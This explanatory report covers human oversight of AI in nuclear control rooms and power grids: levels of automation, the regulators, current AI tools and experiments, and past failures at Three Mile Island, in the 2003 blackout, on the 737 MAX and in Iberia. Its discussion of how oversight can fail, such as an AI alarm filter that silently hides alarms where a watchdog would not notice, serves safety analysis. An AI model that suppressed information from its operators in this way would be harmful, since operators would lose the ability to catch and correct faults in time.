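# Human oversight of AI in nuclear plants and power grids, and the rules that require it

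## What is human oversight of a control system, and where can AI enter it?

Human oversight of a control system is a person's ability and duty to monitor an automatic system, understand its state, and correct or stop it in time. For decades, automatic equipment has made most of the moment-to-moment adjustments in nuclear plants and power grids. Trained people in control rooms supervise it, and regulators write rules on what those people must be able to see, decide and stop. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering these control rooms, mostly to give advice and, in some designs, to act as a controller. How much oversight an AI system needs depends heavily on its position among the existing equipment and people.

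### The layers of control in a nuclear plant

Take a tank whose water level has to stay constant. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with a target and moves a valve to shrink the difference. Most industrial plants use a PID controller for this (proportional, integral, derivative). Its command to the valve, $u$, depends on the error $e$, which is the gap between the target and the measured level:

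$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants, and anyone with the formula can calculate what the controller will do after a given history of errors.

Many reactors have a steam generator, a harder-to-control version of this tank in which heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. At Duke Energy's McGuire and Catawba plants, operators used to control its water level by hand at low power, and their "tricky manual manipulations" sometimes ended in an automatic reactor shutdown. A controller took over this task as part of a digital upgrade that began in 2006, according to *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* by NEI, the US industry association.

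The protection system is separate from the controllers and shuts down or isolates the plant when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person. Its best-known action is the scram, a rapid reactor shutdown. *Reactivity Control Systems*, a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the protection system starts a scram automatically. The separation is incomplete in the design covered by the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, where the instruments for controlling steam generator level also supply signals to the protection system.

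Next, the operators in the control room have authority to act on the plant. They start and stop equipment, follow written procedures, diagnose faults and take over from automatic controllers when necessary. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) states the general principle that people should be in charge of the automation, able to redirect it, stop it and assume control. It still allows for the automatic scram, because people cannot perform some actions reliably in the time available. Human oversight of a reactor has therefore never required a person to approve every action beforehand.

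The control loop is everything that changes the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. This definition follows *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden project, a research programme in Norway on people and technology in nuclear control rooms. Engineers do maintenance planning, design work and reviews of past incidents outside the loop, where they have more time to think through the implications.

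### The same layers on a power grid

In a power grid, the quantity that must stay constant is frequency, which drifts when generation doesn't match consumption. Automatic generation control corrects the drift. Every few seconds, a computer compares the frequency and the power flowing to neighbouring areas with their scheduled values, then signals generators to produce more or less. Protective relays are the grid's counterpart to a reactor's protection system. They detect abnormal currents and voltages and open circuit breakers to isolate a faulty line in a fraction of a second. The analogy with a scram is imperfect because opening a line shifts its power onto other lines, which may then overload.

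System operators oversee the grid through an energy management system, software that collects measurements from across the network and estimates its overall state. Its real-time contingency analysis tool simulates the loss of a line or generator and flags any limits that the loss would break. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes how American operators use it. Standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require a real-time assessment every 30 minutes, and operators respond to a predicted violation without waiting for the failure that would cause it. Much as other experts do under time pressure, they recognise a familiar type of situation and imagine how a response would play out, supplementing that mental check with the physics-based simulation.

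### Kinds of AI

Kroposki (2025) notes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that energy companies "have been using AI in energy systems for decades". The older tools included expert systems, which use hand-coded rules from specialists. Most current AI is machine learning (ML), software whose behaviour developers fit to data. A fixed ML model stops changing once training ends. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, confirm that such a model gives the same output for the same input, and so can treat it in many ways like ordinary software. But the model can still be wrong in the same way every time, especially in conditions missing from its training data. Some models keep learning in service, so the tests that engineers ran before installation apply only to an earlier version.

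Reinforcement learning produces a controller by having software try out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting it to favour actions that earn a higher numerical reward. HADREC, which appears in work by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applies this method to emergency control of a grid. Engineers specify the aim by writing the reward, but training determines how the controller pursues it, so the finished controller has nothing like the three PID constants for a reviewer to read.

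A large language model (LLM) is an ML model trained on text. It can serve as an assistant that answers questions or as an agent that also issues commands through software tools, often over many steps. It handles a far wider range of inputs and outputs than a level controller does, and it can produce fluent false statements, which is why Bye holds that nobody can trust it completely.

For oversight, how the software connects to the equipment matters at least as much as what kind of software it is. Advisory AI affects the plant or grid only if a person acts on its output, while acting AI changes the plant or grid directly unless something stops it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is advisory if it only displays a suggested valve position. An LLM agent with permission to change that position is acting AI, even if it looks like a chatbot.

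### Where AI can enter the loop

Bye draws the control loop as a diagram that grows outward from the tank, and marks places where AI could go. The innermost of these is the controller. Bye cites a chemical industry case, presented at an NRC conference in 2024, in which engineers could not use a PID controller for a tank and instead trained an ML agent, which then worked perfectly. Before a nuclear plant could use such an agent, the agent would have to be confined to a limited set of inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for exactly its intended use.

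The case for such a controller rests on answers to the three questions by which the NRC defines risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? According to Bye, confinement and testing address the first two, and the back-up safety systems address the third. The back-up systems can do this only if the fault that misleads the controller does not also affect the protection system. Where the controller and the protection system share level instruments, as in the Westinghouse design, engineers have to demonstrate that it does not.

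Bye considers the protection system unready for AI. The industry has been sceptical of using even conventional digital electronics there. One proposal would let AI run alongside traditional equipment, with the safety claim based on the traditional equipment.

In the control room, AI could filter alarms, suggest a diagnosis, or help operators through a procedure. Alarm filtering is appealing because a disturbance can set off more alarms than anyone can read, and Kroposki observes that even regular weather can cause many alarms on a grid. An alarm filter fits the definition of advisory AI, but not perfectly, because the operator still takes every action but can't disagree with the filter's decision to hide an alarm without knowing about the alarm.

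In another box in the diagram, AI bypasses the control room and runs the plant, though operators may be able to interrupt it. Bye thinks this might be acceptable where the worst case is tolerable, for instance at a remote underground site or on the moon, but expects that normal industrial plants will still need some kind of human oversight. The remaining boxes, which lie outside the loop, are maintenance, searches through reports of past events, and the centre that defends the plant against cyber-attacks.

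### Why advice, action and off-line analysis need different scrutiny

These uses differ mainly in whether anyone can check the output before it takes effect. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) plot AI by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the AI is in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). For AI whose failure could significantly affect safety, the regulators want robust verification if people can check the output first, as when AI helps to design a safety system, because an error that slips through stays hidden. If people cannot verify such AI's output within a reasonable time, as with AI-optimised control algorithms, either the AI has to function properly or a more robust component has to contain its failure.

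Advice to an operator during a disturbance falls between these cases. A person stands between the AI and the plant, but that person may have only minutes to respond and other tasks to handle. Establishing that the arrangement is safe requires testing whether operators notice when the AI is wrong, as well as testing the software itself. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?", and suggests that operators may not need an explanation of an AI system's inner workings if it gives them the reasons for its conclusions.

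Off-line analysis gets the lightest regulation, mostly with good reason, but it can still affect the reactor over time. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that studies maintenance data from the turbine plant and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips unnecessarily more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. The way a tool is used can also change. In Bye's view, an LLM that searches old event reports for an engineer raises few regulatory concerns, but once someone connects it to a system that advises operators in real time, it belongs inside the control loop and needs the corresponding scrutiny.

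### Levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. Researchers have long wanted to describe degrees of automation, not just whether it is present. An early scale had ten points, from full human control to full computer control. Choi and Kim (2026) explain in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* that a single scale like this cannot describe a system that analyses information automatically but leaves all the action to people.

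*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work of controlling a system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each. An AI diagnosis tool may highly automate the first two functions and leave the last entirely to people. A reactor's protection system highly automates all four, but only for a very narrow task.

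For nuclear plants, O'Hara and colleagues adapted an aviation scale into five levels, which divide the work as follows.

| Level | What the automation does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Nothing | Performs every task |
| Shared operation | Performs parts of a task | Performs the other parts |
| Operation by consent | Acts when the operator directs it to | Monitors closely, approves actions, may intervene |
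| Operation by exception | Performs all tasks except in specified situations | Approves critical decisions in those situations, may intervene |
| Autonomous operation | Performs all tasks | Monitors, and takes over if necessary, feasible and permitted |

Choi and Kim apply similar levels to software that guides operators through procedures. Under consent, the software waits until the operator presses a button such as "Execute". Under exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time. O'Hara and colleagues use "exception" to mean that critical decisions in specified situations need a person's approval. If an operator does not respond to such a decision, because they are distracted or have not understood the message, the system takes the action under Choi and Kim's definition but not under O'Hara and colleagues'.

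Choi and Kim say the decisive change comes when software first gains the power to act, even with the operator's consent, because the operator turns from a controller into an approver. Supervision with a power to intervene goes a step further. The action goes ahead by default, so oversight works only if the person notices the problem and reacts before the harm is done. Review afterwards is a still weaker safeguard because it can correct the next action but not the one under review. It is reasonable for an off-line report but useless against a fast fault.

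The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023–2027 includes a scale specifically for AI. Level 0 means no AI. At the next two levels, insight and collaboration, people make the decisions. At the operation level, a machine decides under human supervision, and the highest level is full autonomy. The plan also separates autonomy from automation. A protection system is automatic because it follows limits that engineers set in advance, whereas training determines when an autonomous system acts and what it does.

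Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question how well these scales predict human performance in complex work. An essay from the National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* disputes the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Both objections are fair, but neither affects the more limited use of the levels, which is to record who has to do what before an action goes ahead. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still has a separate section on automation systems.

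### The regulators

The NRC regulates civil nuclear safety in the United States, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does in Britain and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) does in Canada. For the American grid, NERC develops mandatory reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which certified NERC for this role in 2006, approves them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulate aviation safety, including aircraft certification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act applies across industries and has its own requirements for human oversight.

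Some US government pages now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 called for the change, and the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says both terms refer to the same technologies unless otherwise indicated. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that other federal agencies were still using AI in early December.

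## What does AI do today in nuclear plants and grid control rooms?

AI at nuclear plants mostly searches documents for staff, while its best-established use on power grids is forecasting. In an experiment, AI adjusted the power of a small university reactor, but no commercial reactor in the United States appears to have such a system in service. It is harder to say whether AI on grids only advises or also acts, because machine-learning forecasts can feed automatic equipment without anyone approving them.

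| Use | Status in late 2026 | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistants for nuclear staff, such as NIVA | In use | Advises |
| AI tools for nuclear training simulators | Announced | Advises |
| AI control of PUR-1, a university reactor | Experiment | Acts |
| PROMETHEUS and ADANES, plans for AI-run reactors | Proposed | Would act |
| Forecasts of electricity demand, wind and sunshine | In use | Advises, but can also feed automatic dispatch |
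| eGridGPT, an assistant for system operators | Research design | Advises |
| Agents that reroute power by switching lines | Simulated competitions | Act, in simulation |

### Document assistants in nuclear plants

The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and NEI, all industry bodies, helped to develop it. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA has two parts. One uses sources such as NRC guides, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other finds reports of past events at plants and lets users ask follow-up questions about them.

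Suppose an engineer asks whether a certain kind of pump has failed at other plants. NIVA searches for relevant records using FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. FERMI converts text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can find a report of the same fault even if it uses different words. A language model then writes an answer based on those records. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) includes this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, in the proposed design. The engineer reads the answer, can open the records it cites, and decides what to do about the pump.

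Citations protect well against invented facts because the engineer can compare a sentence with its source, but they protect much less against omissions. If the search misses the one report that describes the same failure, the engineer can still reach the wrong conclusion even when every citation is correct.

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, writes that field-testing proved an earlier Atomic Canyon product could work without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rates. Austin, who works at EPRI, showed screenshots of the NIVA pilot to the NRC in March 2026 and labelled them all "unverified output", which seems the safer way to treat them.

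Plant operators had offers to integrate AI into operations at nearly all of the 94 US reactors in 2026, and they accepted most of these offers, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how many reactors use NIVA. Atomic Canyon has made NIVA available to the whole fleet after a six-month pilot. Early users in the pilot included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

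The word "operations" is also used loosely here. According to the same report, the language models behind NIVA and the products of Nuclearn, another nuclear AI company, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Plants have mostly used AI for paperwork and research. They have to document their compliance with regulations and their response to every potential problem, and they are losing experienced staff. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argues that nuclear power cannot grow as planned unless generative AI expands what the workforce can do. But he doesn't expect AI to make decisions about running a plant, even in the long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report.

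Some plants had such tools before NIVA. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced a system for Diablo Canyon in California that searches the plant's archive of more than two billion pages. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes AI agents that support maintenance teams at Southern Nuclear, including one for past operating experience.

Blue Wave AI Labs developed ThermalLimits.ai with Constellation and Southern Nuclear to forecast thermal limits in boiling water reactors, according to an item on the page of the Nuclear News article *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. These limits restrict how much heat the fuel may produce. A wrong forecast could lead engineers to plan operations with less safety margin than they think they have, although the forecast itself cannot move a control rod.

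NIVA may soon move closer to the control loop. EPRI is leading work on a third assistant, for troubleshooting, that would suggest why a component is failing and guide staff through the diagnosis step by step. Austin's schedule put its release in the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. It would still be advisory, and its suggestions would include citations for engineers to check before they touch any equipment. However, an operator may not have time to check them during a disturbance.

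### AI in training simulators

Nuclear operators practise on simulators that reproduce the control room and the plant's behaviour. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions announced in October 2026 that they would add AI to these simulators. Instructors could describe a training scenario in ordinary language, and the software would build it. The software would also summarise trainees' performance, write quizzes tailored to them and explain the physics of their plant.

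This could affect the people who oversee a reactor, though none of it acts on the reactor itself. If the software gives a convincing but wrong explanation of why pressure rises during a fault, trainees may carry that misunderstanding into the real control room. An instructor who knows the plant well is the obvious safeguard.

Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators, a more ambitious product that would bring its AI into the control room. The companies have announced the work but have not reported any use of it in a plant.

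### Experiments with AI control of a reactor

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced that a reinforcement-learning model had helped to adjust the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The researchers linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Software at these remote sites calculated instructions for an auxiliary control rod, which moved without anyone at the reactor handling it. The team did this first with an ordinary automatic control loop and then added the reinforcement-learning model.

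This was acting AI, but it had the modest task of smoothing out small fluctuations to hold the power steady. The reactor's own safety controls could always override it. Keeping a stable reactor steady is much easier than handling a fault, so the experiment is better evidence that the connection works than that the AI could run a power plant.

PUR-1 is also unusual because it was the first reactor in the United States licensed to operate with fully digital instruments and controls, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026). A digital twin is a computer model that stays synchronised with a physical system and exchanges data with it in both directions. Nuclear facilities that isolate their networks typically let data flow only one way, from the plant to the model. This one-way link is a safeguard because AI that receives the data can give bad advice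 but can't send commands to the plant.

Theos and colleagues want a reactor's digital twin to forecast far enough ahead that someone can evaluate a recommendation before acting on it. They note that most nuclear digital twins are still conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test environments, and that only a few have been validated in operating reactors.

ACORN, another Idaho project, uses model-predictive control. Unlike a PID controller, which works from measured errors, a model-predictive controller forecasts how the reactor would respond to different sequences of commands and picks the best one. In a simple version, it chooses the commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that minimise

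$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (y_k - r_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (u_k - u_{k-1})^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the predicted power at step $k$, $r_k$ is the target, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for abrupt changes in the command. The controller carries out only the first command, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Engineers can rule out any sequence of commands that would push a temperature past its limit.

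ACORN can use machine learning to make the forecast, but then how reliably it enforces a limit depends on the model's accuracy. If the model predicts 600 degrees and the true result is 650, the reactor will exceed a 620-degree limit even though the controller calculated that it wouldn't.

By March 2026, ACORN had controlled a simulated microreactor, including after one of the pipes that carry heat away from its core failed, and hardware tests were in progress. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) proposes testing it on PUR-1 against sensor drift, false data from an attacker, and loss of the remote connection. Tests with people in the loop were still only planned, and until they happen, the developers can't know whether an operator would notice the controller going wrong.

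Autonomous reactors may not need AI. Agarwal reports a survey of reactor developers, equipment vendors, universities and others that drew 47 responses. Only 21% considered AI necessary for autonomy. Conventional controllers can run equipment unattended, and a reactor licensed without relying on its operators need not contain any AI.

### Plans for AI-run reactors

PROMETHEUS, a project of Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA, would give AI a much larger role. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January 2026 that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention", according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. Yet the government programme behind the project promises "human-in-the-loop" AI across the life of a plant. The two descriptions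 could be compatible only if someone specifies which decisions humans will still make.

PROMETHEUS is meant to use data from existing research reactors and from MARVEL, a microreactor that the laboratory expects to connect to its own small grid in late 2027 or early 2028. So far the project consists mostly of computing work and plans.

China's counterpart, also a plan, is an AI design for ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In an accelerator-driven reactor, a particle beam supplies neutrons to fuel that can't sustain a chain reaction alone, so switching off the beam stops the chain reaction. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) cites a China Daily report that lists five layers in the design: shared data, models of the physics, control of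 the physical system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution".

The control layer would presumably be acting AI. "Continuous evolution" could be harder to approve if it means that the models keep learning in service. Zaremba objects that today's language models are too opaque to provide the transparency that nuclear safety requires. This objection applies most strongly to any language model in the control layer and less to one that drafts maintenance reports. China is developing a platform to verify the academy's design, which is still far from an operating AI-run reactor.

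### AI in grid control rooms

Grid operators have to schedule generation before they know exactly how much electricity people will use or how hard the wind will blow. Machine learning suits this problem because there are years of weather and consumption records to train on, and operators can soon check each forecast against the actual result. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations includes forecasting among AI's uses. So does *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid.

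Some grid operators use AI forecasts both as advice and as input to dispatch software, which recalculates every few minutes how much each generator should produce and sends out the instructions automatically. An error in a forecast can therefore affect the grid before anyone has looked at the forecast. The forecast influences the instructions, but the dispatch software sets them, following written rules and keeping power flows within the limits of the lines.

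Decision support for system operators is less mature. In ISON's *AI in power systems* (2024), a group of system operators from several countries described it as a subject of "significant research scoping work". In 2025, ERCOT wrote that such systems "can assist" its operators with real-time recommendations, which is a weaker claim than saying they already do.

eGridGPT (Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer), a design from the American national energy laboratory NREL, shows how an LLM could fit into this work. The LLM interprets the situation on the grid and the written operating procedures, then suggests actions, such as reducing the output of one generator and raising that of another. A physics-based simulation tests these suggestions. The system operator reads the resulting recommendation and decides whether to follow it, and only the operator's command reaches the grid.

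The simulation is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the language model sounds. If a suggestion would overload a line, the simulation should show it. But the simulation needs accurate data about the current state of the grid. If a faulty signal shows a line in service when it is out, the language model and the simulation may both use that signal, and the operator will then see a bad recommendation that appears to be independently confirmed.

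Other researchers have trained AI to choose the actions itself. In 2019 the French transmission company RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which software agents operate a simulated grid. An agent can switch lines on and off or change how they connect inside a substation to divert power from an overloaded line. This is often cheaper than paying generators to change their output.

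A substation with $n$ connections, each of which can go to either of two busbars (the conductors that join lines together), has $2^{n-1}$ distinct arrangements. Ten connections give 512 arrangements, and three such substations together give more than 134 million. Operators can't compare them all in the minutes available, so they rely on a few familiar ones. Reinforcement learning lets an agent find useful arrangements through practice, including some that an operator might never have considered.

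Later competitions made the task more realistic. In 2020, an opponent in the simulator disconnected lines at bad moments, and a 2021 edition scored agents on whether they warned a human operator before failing. Early warning matters for oversight because an operator who takes over after an overload has begun may have too little time to fix it.

### How certain is it that acting AI is not in service?

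There is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that AI does not control commercial reactors in the United States. The language models from NIVA and Nuclearn do not control plant equipment, and in July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory still presented small power adjustments by AI at a university reactor as a milestone. This doesn't rule out a machine-learning controller on minor equipment. Much less information is public about reactors elsewhere.

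AI may already be changing power flows on the grid, even if no control room lets it switch lines. Many companies own batteries, wind farms and other equipment whose software directly changes the flow of power, and some of that software may well use machine learning. The system operator would see the effects without necessarily knowing what caused them.

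## Which failures is the human there to catch?

An operator who sees something go wrong without knowing the cause has to find the cause before doing anything useful about it. Oversight can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where the available time runs from the start of the fault to the point at which nobody can prevent the damage. In a nuclear accident, a blackout in North America, two air crashes and a blackout in Spain and Portugal, people ran out of time for different reasons. All of these involved conventional automation, and AI can fail in the same ways as well as in some new ones.

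### A misleading indication: Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Automatic equipment shut down the turbine and then the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

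The plant had installed a lamp in the control room because the valve had stuck open during start-up tests. The lamp was lit whenever the solenoid that opened the valve had power. When the power went off, so did the lamp, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The lamp correctly showed the command to the valve, but no instrument directly showed the valve's position. According to the NRC, alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant.

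The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which also pointed to the leak, but the operators put this down to a small leak they already knew about. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank beneath the valve, was high, so they thought the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were replacing the lost coolant. They also had a second real fault to deal with, because both backup water supplies to the steam generators were shut off when the accident began, as the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported eight days later.

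The operators at Three Mile Island had a lot of time by control-room standards. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak by closing another valve in the same pipe. Part of the core melted, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* states that the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

The operators needed a sensor on the valve itself, or a reason to distrust the lamp. Watching the lamp more carefully would not have helped. An AI adviser that relied on the lamp's signal would have made the same mistake, but one that also compared pipe temperature, pressure and water level might have detected that these readings were inconsistent with a closed valve.

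### A silent loss of monitoring: North America, 2003

Alarms sounded at Three Mile Island, but the system operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, got none after their alarm software stalled at 14:14 on 14 August 2003. They were not notified that it had stalled, and their screens showed no new alarms, just as on a day when the grid was healthy.

A joint US–Canadian task force later reconstructed the afternoon. At 15:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and disconnected. Its power shifted to other lines, and two more failed at 15:32 and 15:41. Neighbouring grid organisations telephoned about trouble on FirstEnergy's lines, but the operators had no alarms matching these reports. The company's computer staff knew that a server had failed. They restarted it, but the alarms did not come back, and they didn't tell the control room that the alarms had been affected. Another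 major line disconnected just before 16:06. The failure then spread within minutes across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

The operators therefore had an hour between the first of these line failures and the uncontrolled cascade. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of these lines failed could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators could have made that cut in time if they had known it was needed.

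The usual safeguard against software that stops running is a watchdog, a separate device that raises an alarm when the software stops sending a regular signal. American grid rules written since 2003 require such a check. A watchdog would be less useful against an AI alarm filter that keeps running but hides an alarm it should show, because the filter would still send its regular signal.

### Automation acting on a bad sensor: the 737 MAX

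The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a false high reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

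NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, describes what the pilots faced on the Lion Air flight. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns that the aircraft is about to stall, and his airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving a tail surface for about 10 seconds. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches, and it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

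Pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cutout switches. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency in which the tail surface keeps moving by itself, and would respond within four seconds. Its engineers tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. They did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not experience the shaking control column or conflicting displays that it would cause.

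This assumption also affected the design, because Boeing in effect relied on pilots in place of a second sensor. It classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond in time. That classification did not require a second sensor input, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

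Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents from between 2015 and 2018 repeated the finding, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. The committee also cites an international review by aviation regulators, which found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to such faults.

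The 10-second result came from a tight turn, so it does not apply to every crew. The Lion Air crew fought MCAS for minutes. Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, which was perhaps the more serious mistake. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds (about 46 kilograms) as the tail surface moved further, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash.

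A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, used the cutout switches and flown on to Jakarta, which is one argument for blaming the pilots in the accident. But the earlier crew used the switches only after several activations, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. Their captain also knew about the aircraft's recent faults from talking to an engineer. KNKT did find weaknesses in the accident crew, including the first officer's difficulty with aircraft handling, which appeared in his training records. Still, a safety assessment has to hold for the pilots an airline actually employs, including when they perform worse than usual.

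Finding the right switches was not always enough either. The Ethiopian crew apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The switches appear from the flight data to have been back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The most useful warning would have been Boeing's message that the two angle sensors disagreed. It never appeared because faulty software left it out on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT found that the missing message also kept the mechanics from fixing the sensor before the fatal flight. The surviving captain had reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or the runaway stabiliser. He had controlled the fault without understanding it, so the next crew flew with the same fault.

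### Events too fast for people: Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because the voltage rose too high. The rise depended largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output:

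$$Q = P \tan\varphi$$

Here $P$ is the power the plant delivers, $Q$ is the reactive power it absorbs, and $\varphi$ is a constant angle. If a plant delivering 100 megawatts absorbs 20 units of reactive power, it absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 megawatts. The voltage then rises, and if it rises far enough, protective equipment disconnects other plants. Those plants then stop absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises further.

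This timeline combines two sources. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) is a presentation of the official findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the same investigation in detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation involves the wider European grid |
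| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
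| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete |

The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and 22 more before Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. Spain controlled voltage partly with shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors. Operators had to decide to connect them and then do so by hand. About 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators could not connect the rest in time.

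They had disconnected some of these coils only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. They had also reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm the oscillations, which worked but raised the voltage. According to pv magazine, they also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. With one, they might have added a safety margin earlier in the day, since the voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30, but by 12:33 it was too late for a person to decide anything.

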